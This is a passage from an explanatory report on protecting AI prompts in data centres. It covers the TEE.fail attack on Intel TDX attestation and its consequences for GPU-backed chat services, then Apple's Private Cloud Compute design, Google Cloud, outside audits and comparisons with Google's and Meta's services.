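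The researchers demonstrated the damage on open networks. BuilderNet, part of the Ethereum blockchain's infrastructure, processes millions of dollars a month and uses TDX to protect users' transactions from the people who run its machines. The team showed that a malicious operator could extract BuilderNet's configuration secrets and trade ahead of users without detection. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026) report in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* that nearly half of Ethereum's blocks come from systems that use trusted computing.

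### How the team borrowed a GPU's report

TEE.fail also undermined Nvidia's GPU attestation. The researchers presented a genuine report from a GPU in a different computer as if that GPU were their own, without stealing a GPU's identity key or reading a GPU's memory.

This worked because the GPU's report shows that a real Nvidia GPU is running in confidential mode somewhere, but not which processor it is attached to. Intel's attestation service, for example, collects independent evidence for the processor and the GPU, and passes the GPU's evidence to Nvidia for checking. A client normally relies on the software in the confidential virtual machine to request the report from that machine's own GPU. Attackers who can forge the processor's evidence can run different software that fetches the report from a GPU elsewhere.

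The team tried this on two applications built with dstack, a toolkit for running programs in confidential virtual machines. One hosted programming notebooks, and the other was a chat interface for a language model. Both passed Nvidia's attestation while their work ran without hardware protection. A user of the chat interface would have had no sign that the operator could read the conversation.

Tapping the GPU itself would be much harder, because its memory sits in the same sealed package as the chip, while a server's main memory is on modules that a technician can unplug. Gu, Valdez and colleagues expect that probing inside the package would often destroy the GPU. The attackers didn't need to tap the GPU, because a false processor statement was enough to get the prompts sent to an unprotected machine.

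### What the stolen key does not open

A certification key can sign statements but can't decrypt data, so a thief who steals one can't read recorded traffic from clients' earlier forward-secret connections to honest servers. The thief also can't read the memory of an honest server in another city without installing a device there too, because that server has its own memory keys. The theft doesn't expose other servers' certification keys or the root keys of Intel and Nvidia.

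Shared secrets can remove this limit. Some services keep a master key in a key service, which releases it to any machine with a valid statement. If the example service did this, an attacker could use one false statement to get the master key and, with a copy of the database, open all 30 million stored conversations.

Secret is a blockchain network for private transactions. All the computers that process its transactions share one master key, which each keeps in hardware-protected memory. Chuang and colleagues extracted one computer's private key directly from its memory and used it to obtain the master key, which broke the confidentiality of the entire network. They could instead have used a forged statement to join the network. Each computer had its own certification key, but this did not help because the network's designers had given them all the same master key.

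### Are physical attacks out of scope?

AMD and Intel both say that physical attacks such as TEE.fail are outside the scope of their technology. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company therefore plans no mitigations. Intel refers to a 2021 publication in which it described the limits of its server memory encryption.

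Excluding physical attacks is consistent, but it does little for customers whose host is dishonest, and many customers want confidential computing because they don't trust the host. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) describes the purpose of this technology as separating who runs the chip from who secures it and who controls the data. But the company that runs the chip usually also has physical access to it. With physical attacks excluded, the hardware protects customers from the host's software but not from a host willing to open the server and spend $1,000.

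The reply is much more convincing for a well-guarded data centre. An employee there would have to open a server, fit the device and take control of the operating system without anyone noticing. Rezabek and colleagues assume that a large cloud provider wouldn't attack its own machines, since the damage to its reputation would far outweigh any gain. This assumption seems reasonable for the company as a whole, but less so for a bribed technician.

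But the guards protect only the servers in their building. An attacker can buy a server of the same type and extract its key at home. If the law firm's laptop accepts every genuine Intel server, it can't distinguish the attacker's false statement from a true one sent by a guarded server. The manufacturers' exclusion is therefore safe only if clients can tell which servers are guarded, and standard attestation doesn't include that information.

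The Hacker News reported in October 2025 that there was no evidence that anyone had used TEE.fail outside research. Such evidence would be hard to find, because an attacker who extracts a key from their own server leaves no trace on anyone else's.

### Revoking a stolen key

Intel publishes lists of revoked certificates. Once a stolen key's certificate is listed, clients that check the list will reject the attacker's statements. Sakurai warns that revocation can be slow, because someone first has to report the compromise to the manufacturer, which then has to act on it.

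The larger difficulty is finding out which key to revoke. A forged statement still contains the identity of the chip whose key signed it, so the same chip might seem to be in two places at once, or to serve far more sessions than one server could. Only someone who sees many clients' statements could spot this. If the attacker diverts 1,000 sessions a day and discovery takes 30 days, 30,000 sessions will have been diverted before the key is revoked. The attacker can then buy another server and start again.

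Intel could revoke every server of the affected types, but that would also cut off all the uncompromised ones. An update wouldn't make the servers safe again because, according to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has indicated that new microcode, the low-level code inside a processor, can't change how existing processors encrypt memory.

### Accepting only listed machines

A client can protect itself from unknown servers by accepting only those on a list. Each processor has a unique identifier, and the manufacturer's certificate ties the certification key to that identifier. An attacker who steals a key from an unlisted server can forge the measurement but not the identifier, so the client rejects the statement.

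If the example service lists its own 1,000 servers, a key from a server that the attacker bought opens no sessions. The attacker would need a key from one of the listed servers, which are all behind guards. Such a key could still open up to 1,000,000 sessions a day until the service removes that server from the list.

Several organisations have proposed ways to maintain such lists.

| Scheme | Who vouches for a server | Main limitation | Status by late 2026 |
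|---|---|---|---|
| AMD's provider keys | A cloud provider registered with AMD | Covers only AMD processors, and apparently only cloud providers | Part of AMD's specification |
| Intel's ownership endorsements | The server's owner, or someone acting for it | Covers only Intel processors | Draft standard with open-source tools |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | Several organisations, by majority vote | Costly checks for every new server | Shared registry |
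| TEE Anchor | Any organisation that manages servers | Clients must obtain and trust each organisation's certificates | Working prototype |

In AMD's scheme, a cloud provider's servers sign their statements with a key that identifies the provider. The other three schemes keep the server's own key and add a signed record of who owns the server or where it is located.

Checking the extra certificate added only about 5 milliseconds to an attestation in tests of TEE Anchor. The organisation can also withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer.

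Intel's endorsements are weaker on this point. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines no direct way to revoke a single endorsement, although an owner can revoke the certificate that signed a whole batch. Intel's tool makes endorsements valid for five years by default. If a company sells a server after two years without resetting it, the buyer has up to three years to extract the server's key and pose as the previous owner. A reset gives the server a new identity that the old endorsement doesn't cover. Bronk and colleagues recommend a reset at every change of ownership, and shorter lifetimes for owners who can renew endorsements automatically.

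A dishonest supplier could also extract a server's key before selling the server to a trusted data centre. Sakurai treats this as the buyer's responsibility and suggests a reset when the server arrives.

Every list also creates a new trust root. A thief with the organisation's signing key could add any server to the list. But they would still need a certification key from a server that the manufacturer recognises, so stealing one key is no longer enough.

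### Proving where a machine stands

A list shows who claims a server, but the client has to trust the owner about where it is. Rezabek and colleagues designed a check that uses evidence from the data centre's hardware. Many servers contain a TPM, a security chip that records what software the machine started and is separate from the processor's confidential computing features. In their design, the cloud provider issues a certificate for each TPM in its buildings. The client then requires statements from both the processor and the TPM, and compares the software measurements in them.

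An attacker with a stolen Intel key still lacks a TPM that the cloud provider has certified. Borrowing a TPM statement from a real data centre shouldn't work either, because the design links the Intel and TPM statements to the same physical machine. The team built a prototype on Google Cloud. Sakurai cites their figures of about 300 milliseconds for a statement from a virtual TPM and 550 for one from a physical TPM. Sakurai also objects that TPMs have had security flaws of their own.

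*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* argued in June 2025, before TEE.fail, that attestation should include evidence of a trusted data centre, and it mentioned Apple's certified hardware as another approach. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain services began to adopt location checks or lists of approved processors after the attack. These services had the most urgent need because they had let strangers supply the machines.

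### Binding the GPU's report to the processor's

Microsoft, Intel and Nvidia are working on a joint format for attesting a processor and its GPUs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. The draft *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, July 2026) tells clients to release secrets only if every component is trustworthy and bound to the others. An optional field states whether the components are provably bound, with the value "true", "false" or "unknown". A client that wants this protection should therefore reject any result in which the field is missing or is not "true".

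Nertney (2026), a software architect at Nvidia, wrote that one of the problems the industry still has to solve is binding separate components together to prevent relayed or substituted reports.

Binding would stop an attacker from using a distant GPU's report, but it wouldn't stop them from forging the processor's statement. The attacker could buy a real GPU and attach it to an unprotected computer that holds a stolen certification key. The GPU would then encrypt its connection to a machine that the attacker can read. Having to buy a GPU would make the deception more expensive, but the client would still need a list or a proof of location to detect it.

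### Changing the memory encryption

The direct remedy is a processor that encrypts the same data differently on each write. That requires new hardware, and Chuang and colleagues call for more research on how to do this for large memories. In September 2026, Sakurai judged it unrealistic to wait for such a fix.

Until then, programmers can protect a few valuable secrets in software. Intel's paper suggests mixing random values into the data so that the encrypted text no longer repeats. The program has to choose new values at every write, because if it adds randomness only once, an observer can still build a dictionary of the encrypted text, though a larger one. This takes extra storage, and the researchers expect such measures to add a lot of overhead. That might be reasonable for a signing key of a few dozen bytes, but hardly for all of a language model's prompts and intermediate results.

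## Apple's Private Cloud Compute: limiting what one compromised server can read

An iPhone can run small language models itself, but it sends harder tasks to a data centre, where a server must decrypt the request before a larger model can work on it. Apple built Private Cloud Compute (PCC) for these requests. It assumed that an attacker might take over some of the servers, perhaps with physical access, and designed the service so that this attacker could read only a small share of requests and couldn't choose which users they came from.

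Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, found that Apple devices use PCC even for everyday tasks such as summarising an email. The devices don't tell the user when they send a request to PCC, and they have no setting that keeps every request local.

### From the phone to one server

Suppose the law firm's employee asks an iPhone to summarise a client's email. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the company's 2024 description of the design, and Dittmar and colleagues' study together give these steps:

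1. The phone proves to Apple's identity service that it may use PCC, and receives an eligibility token.
2. It shows this token to a second Apple service, which issues a batch of single-use tokens.
3. When the employee asks for the summary, a load balancer sends the phone a list of servers that are probably ready.
4. The phone checks each server's certificate. It also checks the server's attestation against a public list of software releases, and drops any server that fails.
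5. The phone encrypts the request with a new key, then encrypts that key separately for each remaining server.
6. It sends everything through a relay run by another company. It attaches a single-use token and the few details Apple needs to choose a model, which Apple's gateway can read.
7. The gateway checks the single-use token and passes the request to one of the listed servers.
8. That server decrypts the request, checks the eligibility token inside it, runs the model, sends back an encrypted answer and deletes the request.

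In an ordinary service, the load balancer decrypts everything that passes through it. Apple gives the example of engineers who turn on extra logging to fix a fault and accidentally record thousands of users' requests. PCC's load balancers can't record the contents of requests because they have no key to decrypt them.

The relay hides the phone's network address from Apple. Mortensen (2025), in *The Unofficial Guide to Apple’s Private Cloud Compute*, identifies its operator as Cloudflare. PCC also uses anonymous tokens, because hiding the address would achieve little if the phone had to log in under the employee's name.

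### How Apple signs a token without seeing it

Apple has to limit PCC to genuine devices without learning which device sent which request. It does this with blind signatures, which let a service sign a number without seeing it.

In a toy version, everyone knows the numbers 3 and 33, and only Apple knows the private number 7. The phone needs a signature on the serial number 19. It picks a secret number, 2, and multiplies 19 by 2^3, which gives 152. It divides this by 33 and sends Apple the remainder, 20. Apple computes 20^7, divides by 33 and returns the remainder, 26. The phone divides 26 by its secret number to get the signature, 13.

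The pair 19 and 13 is the finished token. Anyone can check it by dividing 13^3 by 33, which leaves a remainder of 19. Apple saw only 20 and 26 when it signed, so it can't match the token to the phone that requested it. Real tokens use numbers hundreds of digits long.

A thief who copies the tokens from a phone could use some of Apple's computing capacity. Unlike the mailbox tokens that attackers stole from other AI assistants, these tokens don't give access to anyone's data.

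### What each party can learn

| Party | Key it holds | What it can learn alone |
|---|---|---|
| Apple's identity service | The key that signs eligibility tokens | Which users and devices may use PCC |
| The outside relay | None that opens a request | The phone's network address and the time of each request |
| Apple's token service | The key that signs single-use tokens | That some eligible device wants more tokens |
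| Apple's gateway and load balancers | None that opens a request | Which model a request needs, and when it arrived |
| The server that answers | Its own private key | The text of the request and the eligibility token |

An attacker who controls the relay and the load balancer can match encrypted requests to network addresses but can't read the requests. If the attacker controls the relay and a server, they may be able to use timing to match a readable request to an address. If the attacker controls all three, they can send the employee's requests to the compromised server and read them.

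Apple calls its aim non-targetability, meaning that someone who wants a particular person's data should have to attempt a broad attack on the whole system, which other people are likely to notice. This depends on the separation between Apple and the relay operator. Dittmar and colleagues point out that the user's network address stays private only as long as the two companies don't exchange it.

### One compromised server among 5,000

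Apple doesn't say how many servers PCC has or how many can decrypt each request, so these numbers are only an illustration. Suppose there are 5,000 servers, and the phone encrypts each request to 50 of them chosen at random. One compromised server can then decrypt about 1% of requests. If an attacker controls ten servers, the chance that none of them can decrypt a given request is about 0.99^10, or 90.4%, so the attacker can decrypt about 9.6% of requests.

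If PCC received 1,000,000 requests a day, one compromised server could decrypt 10,000 of them. It would answer only about 200 of those, because the gateway sends each request to one server. To read the rest, the attacker would also have to copy the encrypted requests on their way to other servers.

Apple could have given all its servers the same key, or had the phone encrypt each request to a single server. The second option would cause trouble at busy times, because that server would probably already have work. The last column of the table gives the chance that no server on the list is free when 90% of servers are busy.

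| Servers that can decrypt each request | Requests one compromised server can decrypt | Requests ten can decrypt | Chance that none is free |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 5 | 0.1% | 1% | 59% |
| 50 | 1% | 9.6% | 0.5% |
| All 5,000 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

If no listed server is free, the request has to wait, or the phone has to get a new list and encrypt the key again. A single server might also fail just after the phone chooses it. With 50 servers on the list, the gateway can nearly always find one that works. A longer list gives the phone more certificates and attestations to check, but it adds little to the size of the request, because the phone encrypts the text only once and adds a small encrypted key for each server.

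PCC's load balancer picks servers that are likely to be ready instead of choosing at random, so a compromised server that always seemed idle might appear on more than its share of lists. An attacker who also controlled the load balancer could put that server on every list, and the server could then decrypt 100% of requests instead of 1%.

For this reason, Apple designed the selection so that auditors can test it statistically. A server that should be on 1% of lists but appears on 20% would stand out. In *PCC*, a review based entirely on Apple's 2024 announcement, the security firm Trail of Bits doubts that this would catch an attacker with so much control. It argues that such an attacker should be able to fake the statistics unless the auditors take their measurements from the network itself.

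### How well this protects a particular person

Apple contrasts PCC with an ordinary cloud service in which every application server has credentials for the entire database. An attacker who takes over one of those servers can look up any user, including people who have never connected to that server. In the example service from the earlier sections, that would expose all 30 million stored conversations. A compromised PCC server has no database like this, and it can decrypt only requests that list it.

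Over time, though, one compromised server can probably decrypt at least one request from any frequent user. If the employee sends 20 requests a day and each has a 1% chance of listing that server, the chance of this is about 18% on the first day and 63% after five days. The attacker can't speed this up for a chosen person without controlling more of the system, but waiting may be enough.

The attacker must also recognise the request. PCC removes the user's identity from the information around the request, but Trail of Bits says it is virtually impossible to filter personal details out of the text itself. An email to the employee probably contains the employee's name, and an attacker could search everything the server decrypts for the name of the law firm. Non-targetability keeps the attacker from steering that email to the compromised server, but doesn't make it anonymous on arrival.

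Trail of Bits still praises the idea, which it says was new to machine learning. The same idea may also help protect against GPU flaws. In 2024, the firm had disclosed LeftoverLocals, a flaw that let one program read a language model's answers to another user on the same GPU. Apple's M2 chips were still vulnerable when the review appeared. To use such a flaw against a particular person, an attacker has to get onto the machine handling that person's request, which PCC makes difficult.

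### How long a server has anything to steal

PCC also limits what an attacker can find after taking over a server. The server deletes each request once it has answered, and Apple promises that PCC keeps no user data in any form. Two further measures guard against mistakes in the deletion software.

First, a separate security processor, the Secure Enclave, encrypts the server's data volume with a random key. It makes a new key at every restart and keeps no copy of the old one, so anything programs wrote to the volume before the restart becomes unreadable. Destroying the key works well here because nobody needs the data again and there are no backups to track down.

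As a second measure, PCC periodically discards the memory areas that programs use for requests and starts again with fresh ones. This limits how long leftover prompts, like those on the llama.cpp server described earlier, can remain in memory, but it doesn't prevent them.

An attacker who stays on the server can still read each new request. Erasing storage also doesn't protect encrypted requests that the attacker recorded earlier if the server still has the private key to decrypt them. Apple says the Secure Enclave prevents anyone from copying that key, so the attacker would have to use it on the server.

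Newer features make it harder for PCC to delete all data after each request. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' published documents, lists the topics in Apple's revised PCC security guide. One is an agent that holds a conversation over a lasting connection, with "bounded cross-request state". Some information therefore survives from one request to the next, so a compromised server might be able to read an entire conversation instead of one question. The guide also describes servers that check other servers' attestations on the phone's behalf. If one were compromised, it might approve a server the phone would have rejected.

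### Running PCC on Google's machines

For its first two years, PCC ran only on servers that Apple had designed around its own chips. In June 2026, Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announced that some new features would run on Google Cloud, with Nvidia GPUs and Intel processors. Apple had built its new models with technology from Google's Gemini models. According to *Powering the next era of Confidential AI* (Patil and Lagar-Cavilla, 2026), the Google Cloud servers use Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, Intel's TDX technology for confidential virtual machines, and Titan, a Google-designed security chip that checks how each machine starts.

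TEE.fail, the attack described in the previous section, works on TDX machines that an attacker can physically access, and Google's staff have physical access to these machines. Apple says it doesn't rely on confidential computing alone, and it has added three protections relevant to such an attack.

The first is a hardware ledger, an append-only record of all the Google Cloud hardware in the PCC fleet. If phones accept only machines in the ledger, the ledger protects phones in the same way as the lists of approved machines in the previous section. It doesn't help if someone tampers with a machine already listed.

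The second covers any component that could leak users' data if an attacker took it over. At least two trust roots from independent manufacturers must attest to the software on such a component. If each root had a 1% chance of compromise in a year and the two failed independently, the chance of both being compromised that year would be 1 in 10,000.

Apple doesn't say which roots of trust it pairs. If Intel's processor and Google's Titan chip must both attest to the same machine, a thief with a stolen Intel key would also need a valid attestation from Titan. This pairing would be weaker against Google itself, which designs Titan and houses the Intel servers, and so might be able to defeat both roots.

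The third protection separates the keys from the software that handles requests. Attested keys let phones encrypt requests to a machine they have checked, and Apple keeps these keys in a separate virtual machine that receives no outside input. An attacker who exploits a bug in the model software with a malicious request might read other requests that the software is processing, but can't copy the keys to continue the attack elsewhere. If the keys' virtual machine runs on the same computer as the model software, however, a device attached to the computer's memory might still reach the keys.

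Apple doesn't appear to have confirmed that every protection is in place on Google Cloud. The protections on Apple's own servers had been in use since 2024, but Apple said that PCC on Google Cloud would move gradually towards the complete set during a preview over the summer of 2026. In July, the preview was still expanding, according to InfoQ (2026). Apple was keeping its own servers running alongside Google's, and planned to update its security guide and research programme later in the year. Until Apple confirms that the complete set is in place, it is safer to treat the ledger, the paired trust roots and the separate key machine as announced but unconfirmed.

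Both iOS 26 and iOS 27 ask users for permission before sending data to Google Cloud, according to *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google* (Christoffel, 2026).

### Apple still approves all the software

Every PCC server runs only software that Apple has approved, whether the server is in Apple's building or Google's. Apple's signing authority is therefore a trust root for the whole fleet. If all 5,000 servers in the example accepted a malicious release, letting only 50 of them open each request would give no protection, because all 50 would be compromised.

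Apple uses a public transparency log, which anyone can read and which exposes any attempt to remove or change an old entry. Apple must enter a digest of each software release in the log, and phones refuse to send data to a server whose software isn't listed. Apple also promises to publish the software itself, so researchers can compare it with the digest and look for anything harmful.

This makes some attacks much riskier for the attacker. Neither a dishonest employee nor a government with a secret order could quietly put special software on one server, because phones would refuse to use that server. They would have to list the software publicly, and the entry would remain as evidence. Microsoft's mail service had no comparable check for the login tokens that Storm-0558 forged.

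But a harmful release can be logged just as a good one can, and phones will trust either. Apple has up to 90 days after listing a release to publish the software, so in the worst case a harmful version could process requests for three months before any outsider had a copy to examine. Even after publication, someone still has to find the problem, which is harder because Apple has released only part of the source code. Dittmar and colleagues note that researchers also can't rebuild the programs from source to check that the two match.

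An outsider who stole Apple's software-signing key would still have to get an entry into the log and install the software they had signed on a server with a valid PCC certificate. These are real obstacles for a thief but much less so for Apple, which controls the signing key, the log and the certificates, and also writes the software the phone uses to check them. Trail of Bits concluded that attestation gives users only limited guarantees, because Apple effectively owns the attestation keys.

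Apple requires several people to take part in certifying each server, which must pass five checks before an offline certificate authority signs the result. Apple photographs the components of each of its own servers at high resolution during manufacture, seals the server and inspects it again on arrival. An outside observer watches this process. EY, an accounting firm, examined the process for the year to April 2026 and judged Apple's controls effective. EY didn't assess the guards and locks at the three companies that house some of the servers, or the AI service itself.

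### What outside researchers found

Apple lets anyone run PCC's server software in a simulated server on a Mac. Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* lists rewards, including up to $1 million for a remote attack that lets the attacker run their own code with full permissions.

One researcher used the simulation to find a serious flaw in the program that sets up a server at startup. According to Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026), the flaw allowed an attacker to write files with full administrator rights and redirect the server's operating data to their own machine. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), states only that an attacker with a privileged position on the network might have been able to leak sensitive information. Apple fixed the flaw and paid $150,000.

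Neither the certificates nor the log could have stopped an attack through this flaw, because the flawed software was the genuine, published version. The 1% and 9.6% in the earlier example assume that an attacker has to compromise servers one at a time. A flaw in shared software lets the same attack work on any server the attacker can reach, so losing many servers together is much more likely than it would be under that assumption. However, because Apple had made the software available to study, an outsider found the flaw and reported it.

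Dittmar and colleagues studied the other end of the connection. They examined the software on Apple's devices and changed the stored tokens to see how the servers reacted. The devices did follow the published protocol, but the team found several differences between Apple's documentation and its servers' behaviour:

- The team could use a single-use token between two and five times before the service rejected it.
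- Tokens from one Mac worked on another, and the service accepted a single-use token together with an eligibility token that hadn't produced it. Apple's documentation says the service checks for this.
- The servers didn't verify the signature on the eligibility token, although the published source code includes that check.

None of these faults let the team read anyone's requests. They mainly weaken Apple's control over who uses the service and how much. An attacker would still need a valid single-use token to get access. But the missing signature check could become a problem if Apple later relies on eligibility tokens to block abusive users.

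The team's fourth finding does concern privacy. Each single-use token comes with a random value that links it to the user's eligibility token. Anyone who has both tokens and this value can tell which requests came from the same device. Apple sends all three only to the server that processes the request, so the gateway can't link requests this way. A compromised server could, and it might build a profile from one person's requests. If one of them included the employee's name, the attacker would know who had sent the rest.

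In early 2026, the study also tested whether PCC's answers depended on a user's earlier requests, and found that they didn't. This is what one would expect if the servers keep nothing, but it can't prove this, because a server could store a request without using it in an answer.

### What the limits cost

PCC's engineers work without many of the usual tools for running a large service, such as remote login and general-purpose logs. Only measurements that Apple has defined and reviewed in advance can leave a server. These limits prevent an administrator from copying users' data during an outage, but they also make the outage harder to diagnose. Trail of Bits adds that Apple may not notice if people start asking questions unlike those it trained its models on, because engineers can't look at the requests.

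Anonymous requests make billing difficult too. Mortensen gives the example of a customer with an allowance of 2,000 tokens of text. To enforce that limit exactly, the provider must know which requests belong to the customer, which PCC is designed to hide. Apple avoids the problem by offering the service free on its devices and limiting how many single-use tokens each device can get. An AI company that charges for every request would need another solution, such as selling anonymous tokens in advance.

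The phone also has to collect tokens, check dozens of servers and encrypt the request in what Mortensen estimates is roughly six layers. He gives no measurements of the delay this adds. It probably matters little for a summary that takes several seconds to write, but more for a spoken conversation.

### How Google's and WhatsApp's systems compare

Meta is one of two other large companies that have built similar services. It announced Private Processing for WhatsApp in April 2025, and Mortensen calls Meta's approach essentially the same as Apple's. Both services aim to process messages on servers that the operator can't look into, but they run on different hardware.

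Google's Private AI Compute, which is separate from its work for Apple, also uses a relay to hide users' network addresses from its servers. The servers attest to one another before they exchange data. According to Google, a server gets its working credentials only if its attestation matches Google's internal reference values. These values serve the same purpose as Apple's public log, but because they are internal, outsiders can't see which software Google has approved. *OpenPcc* (2026), which proposes an open alternative, criticises Google's system for giving researchers no programs to inspect, and Apple's for making its guarantees depend on Apple's own chip.

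Google commissioned an outside audit from NCC Group (2025), which found that, under particular conditions, an attacker might identify a targeted user from the timing of traffic through the relay. The auditors rated this flaw hard to exploit. They also found that a malicious app could use up a victim's quota of certificates and lock them out of the service, though this would not expose their data.
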